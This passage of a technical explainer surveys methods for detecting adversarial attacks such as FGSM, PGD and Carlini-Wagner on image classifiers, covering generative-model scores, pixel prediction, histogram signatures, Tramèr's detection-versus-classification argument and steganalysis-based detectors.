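### Measuring how probable the image is

A distance to the nearest generated digit is closely related to a probability. *PixelDefend* scores an image by multiplying the predicted probabilities of its pixels. On MNIST, a score like this would mostly reflect the background. Suppose the model gives each background pixel a probability of 0.999 of being black and divides the remaining 0.001 equally among the other 255 levels. The natural logarithm of the probability is then −0.001 for a black pixel and −12.4 for one at level 77. Raising 285 background pixels to that level lowers the logarithm for the whole image by about 3,500. A real model might adjust its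 predictions as it processes more grey pixels, but the drop should still be large.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used one model for both classification and detection. Their networks learn how probable an image is together with each of the ten labels, written *p*(*x*, *y*), and the classifier chooses the label with the highest value. The image's probability falls with its squared distance from what the model would draw. They then tested three rules for flagging an image:

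- *p*(*x*), the probability of the image regardless of label, is unusually low
- *p*(*x*, *y*) is unusually low for the label that the classifier chose
- the classifier's ten output probabilities are unlike the average for clean images with that label.

Each threshold was set to flag 5% of clean training digits. The table gives the range over four versions of the model. The detection rates again cover only images that fooled the classifier.

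| ε | Accuracy on FGSM digits | Detected by *p*(*x*) | Detected by *p*(*x*, *y*) | Detected by output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.5–94.3% | 37.0–53.1% | 56.4–66.2% | 89.2–91.6% |
| 0.2 | 74.5–80.3% | 79.8–92.6% | 89.6–97.9% | 90.9–93.1% |
| 0.3 | 38.9–62.0% | 100% | 99.9–100% | 90.3–93.8% |

As the step size grows, the classifier makes more errors, but the detector also catches more of them. For one of the four models, combining the accuracy with the *p*(*x*, *y*) rate shows that 2.5% of all FGSM digits caused an undetected error at ε = 0.1, 2.7% at 0.2 and less than 0.1% at 0.3. A plain FGSM attacker therefore gains little by changing the step size.

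These attacks used the classifier's true gradients. Li and colleagues also checked whether a misleading gradient was protecting their models, as it may have done for Defense-GAN. They attacked substitute networks and estimated the gradient from the classifier's outputs, and both methods did worse than using the true gradient. This makes it less likely that a misleading gradient explains their robustness figures.

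Detection based on *p*(*x*) fails when the altered image still looks like a digit. At one setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught only 11% to 21% of the successful images. Even to people, many of these images looked like something between the original digit and the wrong one. The rule based on output probabilities still caught more than 90%, because this attack tends to stop when two digits are almost equally probable.

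### Predicting hidden pixels

A detector can also hide part of an image and test the classifier's label by predicting the hidden pixels. In *Trust but Verify*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a separate network for each digit, on clean images of that digit only, to predict a block of hidden pixels from the visible ones. If the classifier labels an image "0", the detector gives the visible pixels to the network for 0s and compares its prediction with the hidden pixels. It flags the image if the mean squared error is several times the usual value for clean 0s.

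The centre of the image is a good place to test a supposed 0, because a real 0 is usually empty there. If the image shows a 1, the network predicts black pixels where there is a stroke.

Yi and colleagues used targeted FGSM to turn every MNIST test digit into each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the network's average errors for 0s when it predicted a central square.

| Share of pixels visible | Clean 0s | Other digits that the classifier labels 0 |
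|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.24–0.26 |
| 60% | 0.11 | 0.19–0.24 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.21–0.36 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.22–0.41 |

Hiding a small area works best because it leaves the network enough information to predict clean digits well. With 95% of the pixels visible, the hidden square is 7 by 7 pixels. The largest errors came from 1s and 8s, which have ink in the middle, and the smallest from 6s. Hiding central rows instead gave a narrower gap, with an error of 0.04 for clean 0s and 0.10 to 0.16 for the others.

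This pattern suggests that the method mostly detects a wrong label, not FGSM's grey pixels. A step of 0.25 that brightened half the pixels in a black square would add only about 0.03 to the mean squared error, far less than ink where a 0 should be empty. The method might therefore work against attacks that leave the background black, but it could also flag clean digits that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. A wrong label raises the error less when the hidden area looks similar in both digits. For the networks trained on 2s and 8s, clean digits sometimes had a higher average error than adversarial ones, though not when 95% of the pixels were visible. The averages also don't show the variation between images, which determines how many false alarms a threshold would cause.

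Yi and colleagues support the general approach with a proof. Suppose an ideal model includes all the standard forms of an 8, and every genuine 8 lies within a distance *ρ* of one of them. If a clean 3 is at least *D* away from the nearest standard 8, a perturbation shorter than *D* − *ρ* can't bring it close enough to pass as an 8. With *D* = 8 and *ρ* = 2, for instance, the detector would catch every such perturbation shorter than 6, which is just above the average FGSM perturbation length of 5.9. The proof assumes a perfect model of genuine digits, which a real network only approximates.

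### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model can also make the cleaned copy, a method called purification. The defender adds random noise to the suspect image, then uses a model trained on clean images to remove the noise in small steps. Because the clean digits have black margins, the model should also remove FGSM's grey background. The defender can then compare the classifier's predictions before and after, as in feature squeezing, or measure the distance between the two images, as with Defense-GAN.

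The amount of noise has to suit the attack. Too little may leave part of the perturbation in place, while too much may cause the model to draw a different digit, which would also cause false alarms on clean images. The diffusion snap-back detector for generated images uses the same cycle, but its results don't show how well the cycle would detect FGSM.

On MNIST, a filter that makes one comparison per pixel restores accuracy to 93% at ε = 0.3, and purification would have to improve on that. Purification is more useful on photographs, where no single cutoff can separate clean pixel values from altered ones.

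## Stronger attacks, informed attackers and photographs

The peak at ε appears because FGSM moves every pixel once, by the same amount, and most MNIST pixels start at exactly 0. The first condition doesn't hold for attacks that take many steps, and the second doesn't hold for photographs.

### Iterative attacks and the comb

Projected gradient descent (PGD) with a max-norm limit takes steps of size α and clips the image after each one, so that no pixel is more than ε from its clean value:

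$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\epsilon,\;x+\epsilon]}\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y))\right)$$

Most programs also clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 at each step (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019, *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*). The table shows one background pixel over five steps with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1.

| Gradient signs | Value after each step |
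|---|---|
| + + + + + | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| + + − + + | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| + + + + − | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| + − − + + | 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| − − − − − | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

FGSM would leave this pixel at 0 or 0.3, but the iterative attack can also leave it at 0.1 or 0.2. With steps of 0.01, there are 29 possible values between 0 and 0.3, and the histogram may show a small peak at each.

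The size of the remaining peak at ε depends on how often the gradient's signs change between steps. For a two-class linear classifier they never change, so the attack produces exactly the FGSM image after ε/α steps. For a neural network, some will change. Suppose half of the background pixels finish at 0, 20% finish at ε, and the other 30% are spread evenly over the 29 values in between. The peak at ε then holds 16% of all pixels instead of about 40%, but each value in between holds only 0.8%, so ε is still easy to identify.

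Saving the image doesn't necessarily remove the comb. A step of 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels, so the teeth end up at levels 3, 5, 8, 10 and so on, with gaps between them. A step of exactly one grey level fills every level, so no comb appears.

Some attack programs stop as soon as the classifier makes an error. If one stops after ten steps of 0.01, no pixel has moved by more than 0.1, so the highest tooth is at 0.1 even if the limit was 0.3. The histogram then shows how far the attack went, which may be less than the limit.

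Many versions of PGD begin at a random point within ε of the clean image. For a background pixel, half of the random offsets are negative, and clipping returns those to 0. The others put the pixel between 0 and ε. Clipping at either limit in later steps erases the offset, but a pixel that never reaches a limit keeps it and ends between the teeth of the comb. A random start therefore blurs the comb but leaves the peaks that clipping produces at 0 and ε.

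### Attacks that minimise the change

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit on individual pixels. In the version that Carlini and Wagner used against detectors, it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for digit *i*, and *t* is the wrong digit the attacker wants. The loss ℓ falls as the score for *t* rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling when *t* leads by κ. The constant *c* sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed.

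At the best image, moving any pixel slightly further would increase the squared distance by as much as it would reduce the loss. Each pixel's change is therefore proportional to its effect on the loss, unless the pixel is at 0 or 1. If one background pixel has ten times the effect of another, it brightens ten times as much, whereas FGSM would brighten both by ε.

The histogram's peak at 0 then becomes lower and gains a slope on its right-hand side, but there is no second background peak. If every pixel changed equally, the attack's average Euclidean distance of 2.05 on MNIST would be a change of 0.073, or 19 grey levels, per pixel. In practice, some pixels change much more and many change much less.

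| Attack on MNIST, with clipping | Background values | Peak at ε |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 or ε | about 40% of all pixels |
| PGD from the clean image | 0, ε and a comb between | lower |
| PGD from a random start | 0, ε and a blurred comb | lower |
| PGD with a Euclidean limit | 0 and a smooth slope | none |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 and a smooth slope | none |

Border pixels are a more durable sign than the peak, because the Carlini-Wagner attack also leaves them slightly above 0. But saving an image rounds border pixels that are less than half a grey level above 0 back to black, and border pixels often have weak gradients, so the border check may work less well on saved images from this attack than on saved FGSM images.

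### Detectors and an attack they had not met

Several detectors did much worse against the Carlini-Wagner attack, even though it was not designed to evade them. One such detector, by Metzen and colleagues, is a small network that takes its input from the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of from the image. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it detects 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM and JSMA. The best version they could train detected 81% of images from their own attack and flagged 28% of clean photographs.

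A detector by Li and Li applies principal component analysis to the inner layers and passes the image through a series of checks. Li and Li had reported that the first check caught 80% of adversarial photographs made with an older attack, with no false alarms. On MNIST, the first check caught 62% of digits altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack and flagged 37% of clean digits. An image has to pass every check, so the false alarms accumulated, and the full series rejected 92% of clean digits.

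Two detectors by Feinman and colleagues gave mixed results. The first runs the classifier 30 times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. On MNIST it detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with fewer than 1% false positives, but only 75% of Carlini-Wagner images. On CIFAR-10 it detected 95% of Carlini-Wagner images. The second detector estimates how typical an image's inner-layer values are for its label. It worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the altered photograph as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

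These results make it hard to predict from FGSM tests alone how a detector will perform. Detectors that use inner layers were no safer as a group than those that use pixels, and success on digits did not guarantee success on photographs, or vice versa.

### What a sound evaluation includes

Carlini and Wagner examined ten early detectors and defeated all of them with attacks that took the detector into account. They therefore recommend testing a detector in stages. The first test uses an attack that is stronger than FGSM but ignores the detector, and a detector that fails it needs no further testing. The second test uses an attacker who knows the detector and its weights. If that attacker succeeds, the third test uses one who knows only how the defender trained the detector.

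The results should include the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a useful detector and a useless one can have the same accuracy. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks and raises no false alarms is 60% accurate, and so is one that catches every attack but flags 80% of clean images.

Carlini and Wagner also ask for tests on datasets besides MNIST and for published code. The code for seven of the ten detectors had not been released, even on request.

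Yu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew their detector. The detector checks whether an image keeps its label under random noise, and how many gradient steps it takes to change that label. Natural photographs tend to keep their label with noise but lose it after a few gradient steps, and the researchers argued that an attacker would find it hard to make an adversarial image that does both. On ImageNet they reported a worst-case detection rate of 49% at a false-positive rate of 20%, where earlier detectors had caught nothing. A stronger attack than the one they used could only lower that detection rate.

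### Why detection may be nearly as hard as classification

A defender cannot try every possible attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a way to judge a detector's claims without attacking it. He considers a classifier that can also reject images. Such a classifier is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered image within ε of it.

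Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on the suspect image. If the detector accepts it, give the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search for any image within ε/2 that the detector accepts, and give that image's label.

If the attacker has moved the clean image by at most ε/2, the search will find an image the detector accepts, because the clean image is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the suspect one. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the suspect image, and so within ε of the clean one. The detector is robust at that distance, so any image it accepts there has the right label.

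Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender repeats each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε if the defender rejects every image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy may be lower.

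Neither construction is practical, because searching all the images within ε/2 is intractable for a neural network, so the proof alone doesn't rule out good detectors. Tramèr also assumes that unlimited computing time during classification would not make classifiers much more robust. He supports this with evidence but cannot prove it. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power, and his construction uses no extra data. If he is right, a claim about a detector at distance ε deserves as much suspicion as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2.

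He applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This estimate is cautious because one image can count as more than one error. The last column shows the best robust accuracy he knew of at half the distance.

| Detector | Data | Distance | Implied accuracy at half the distance | Best classifier |
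|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | max norm 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | max norm 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | Euclidean 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | max norm 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a more robust classifier than anyone had built, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Yu and colleagues' figure of 7% is the most plausible in the table. Subtracting their 51% of missed attacks and 20% of false positives from 100% leaves 29%, and the classifier's ordinary errors presumably account for the rest of the drop to 7%.

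Raghuram and colleagues claimed that their MNIST detector resisted informed attackers who could move a digit by a Euclidean distance of 8.9. That is further than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could submit a clean image of another digit. Later researchers broke many of the 14 detectors with stronger attacks, as Tramèr's comparison would have suggested.

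Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the factor of two well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier provably kept 39% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and one detector provably kept 37% at up to 8/255. Tramèr considers this weaker evidence, because extra computation can help to prove a guarantee.

The theorem applies only to distances that obey the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover patches measured by the number of adjacent pixels changed. It also concerns every possible change within ε. Most of the 14 papers had tested only a few fixed attacks, but Tramèr read their results as claims about all attacks. The check for a peak at ε is meant to detect only FGSM, so the theorem is no reason to doubt it.

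### The histogram of a photograph

Photographs usually have smooth histograms, with no tall peak for FGSM to move. If half of the pixels at each level go up by ε and half go down, the shifted copies overlap and nearly restore the original curve:

$$h'(v) = \tfrac12 h(v-\epsilon) + \tfrac12 h(v+\epsilon) \approx h(v) + \tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,h''(v)$$

Here *h″* measures how sharply the histogram bends, and a smooth histogram bends very little. If a bell-shaped histogram has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, an FGSM step of 8 levels (8/255) raises the standard deviation to 50.6 and lowers the peak by 1.3%. In one colour channel of a 224 by 224 photograph, the most common level has about 400 pixels, and FGSM would lower that count by about five. Chance differences of 20 would be normal, so nobody could see the attack in the histogram.

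Over-exposed photographs are a partial exception. If 5% of the pixels are at level 255, FGSM lowers about half of them to level 247. That adds about 1,250 pixels to a level that normally has a few hundred at most, and the result looks like a faint version of the MNIST signature.

The differences between neighbouring pixels do have a sharp peak, because neighbours in a photograph tend to be alike. When FGSM moves two neighbours the same way, their difference stays the same, but when it moves them in opposite directions, the difference changes by 2ε, or 16 levels. If the signs are independent, half of the differences stay in the central peak and a quarter move to each side. A clean standard deviation of 4 levels then rises to √(4² + 2 × 8²) = 12.

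The same attack therefore widens the histogram of intensities by about 1% but triples the width of the histogram of differences. The effect is usually less clear in practice, because real neighbours don't have fully independent signs and edges also produce large differences. It still explains why detectors for photographs compare pixels with their neighbours.

### Detectors borrowed from steganalysis

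Steganography hides a message in an image by changing its pixels slightly, and steganalysis detects such messages. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as "a sort of accidental steganography".

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, tried one of the oldest steganalysis methods, which predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours. The prediction is half the sum of the four adjacent pixels minus a quarter of the sum of the four diagonal ones. If both sums are 404, the prediction is 202 − 101 = 101. If the clean pixel is also 101 and an attack raises it to 109, it differs from the prediction by 8. The detector averages these differences over the image, giving less weight to detailed areas.

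They tested it on MNIST digits attacked with PGD, so their results don't cover FGSM or photographs. They set the threshold at the highest score among the clean training digits, and no clean image in their tests exceeded it.

| ε | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, ordinary classifier | 0% | 52.9% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detected, adversarially trained classifier | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 84.8% |

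According to the paper's text, detection is perfect above ε = 0.31 for the adversarially trained classifier, but its table lists 13.7% at 0.33. The table is more likely to be right because its detection rates rise steadily with ε.

Schöttle and colleagues found that attacks on the adversarially trained classifier changed more pixels, and changed them more uniformly. The filter can't detect a uniform change, because if an attack raises a whole patch by ε, each pixel's predicted value also rises by ε and the difference between them stays the same. A histogram could still show such a change on MNIST.

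*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used richer statistics on 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The simpler of its two methods, SPAM, takes the differences between successive pixels along a line and estimates how likely each difference is, given the two before it. It uses only differences from −3 to 3, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 probabilities. It computes one set for horizontal and vertical lines and another for diagonals, for a total of 686 numbers per image. The larger method, SRM, predicts pixels in 45 ways and counts combinations of four neighbouring prediction errors, which gives 34,671 numbers. A group of linear classifiers then learns to separate clean from adversarial images.

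They also tried enhanced versions, which give more weight to pixels the attack seems likely to change. The table gives the detection rate, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

| Method | FGSM, 2 levels | FGSM, 8 levels | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 94.3% (5.1%) | 97.1% (2.9%) | 67.8% (30.4%) |
| Enhanced SPAM | 97.0% (2.8%) | 98.1% (1.3%) | 83.0% (19.8%) |
| SRM | 97.9% (2.4%) | 99.0% (1.1%) | 90.9% (11.9%) |
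| Enhanced SRM | 98.1% (1.9%) | 99.4% (0.7%) | 93.4% (7.7%) |

For FGSM, the weights come from the size of the gradient, assuming that pixels with larger gradients are more likely to change. But FGSM changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so the improvement on FGSM images must have another cause.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and suggested that a defender could run several together. That would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. They also say that the method works less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. A digit has only 700 horizontal runs of three differences from which to estimate 343 probabilities, while one colour channel of a 224 by 224 photograph has nearly 50,000.

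A detector trained on one attack can also detect others. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* reports results for SRNet, a neural network for finding hidden messages, trained only on clean ImageNet photographs and their FGSM versions. At a 5% false positive rate, SRNet detected 93.5% of FGSM images, 93.3% of images from PGD with a Euclidean limit and 94.5% of Carlini-Wagner images. The FGSM-trained detectors of Gong and colleagues did much worse on unfamiliar attacks.

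SRM did worse in this study, detecting only 72% of FGSM images, and the researchers could not reproduce Liu and colleagues' results. They suspected that their attacks were finer or that rounding had an effect. Their attacks were certainly finer. They used the smallest FGSM step that fooled the classifier, which gave an average Euclidean distance of 286 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.7 of a grey level for each of the 150,528 colour values. Liu and colleagues' weakest FGSM attack used a step of 2 levels. The Carlini-Wagner images had changed by only about a quarter of a level on the same measure, and SRNet still detected most of them.

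Liu and colleagues argued that attackers could not directly target their detector because it is not a neural network, but left open whether an indirect attack would work. SRNet's detection rate fell sharply against attackers who took SRNet into account.
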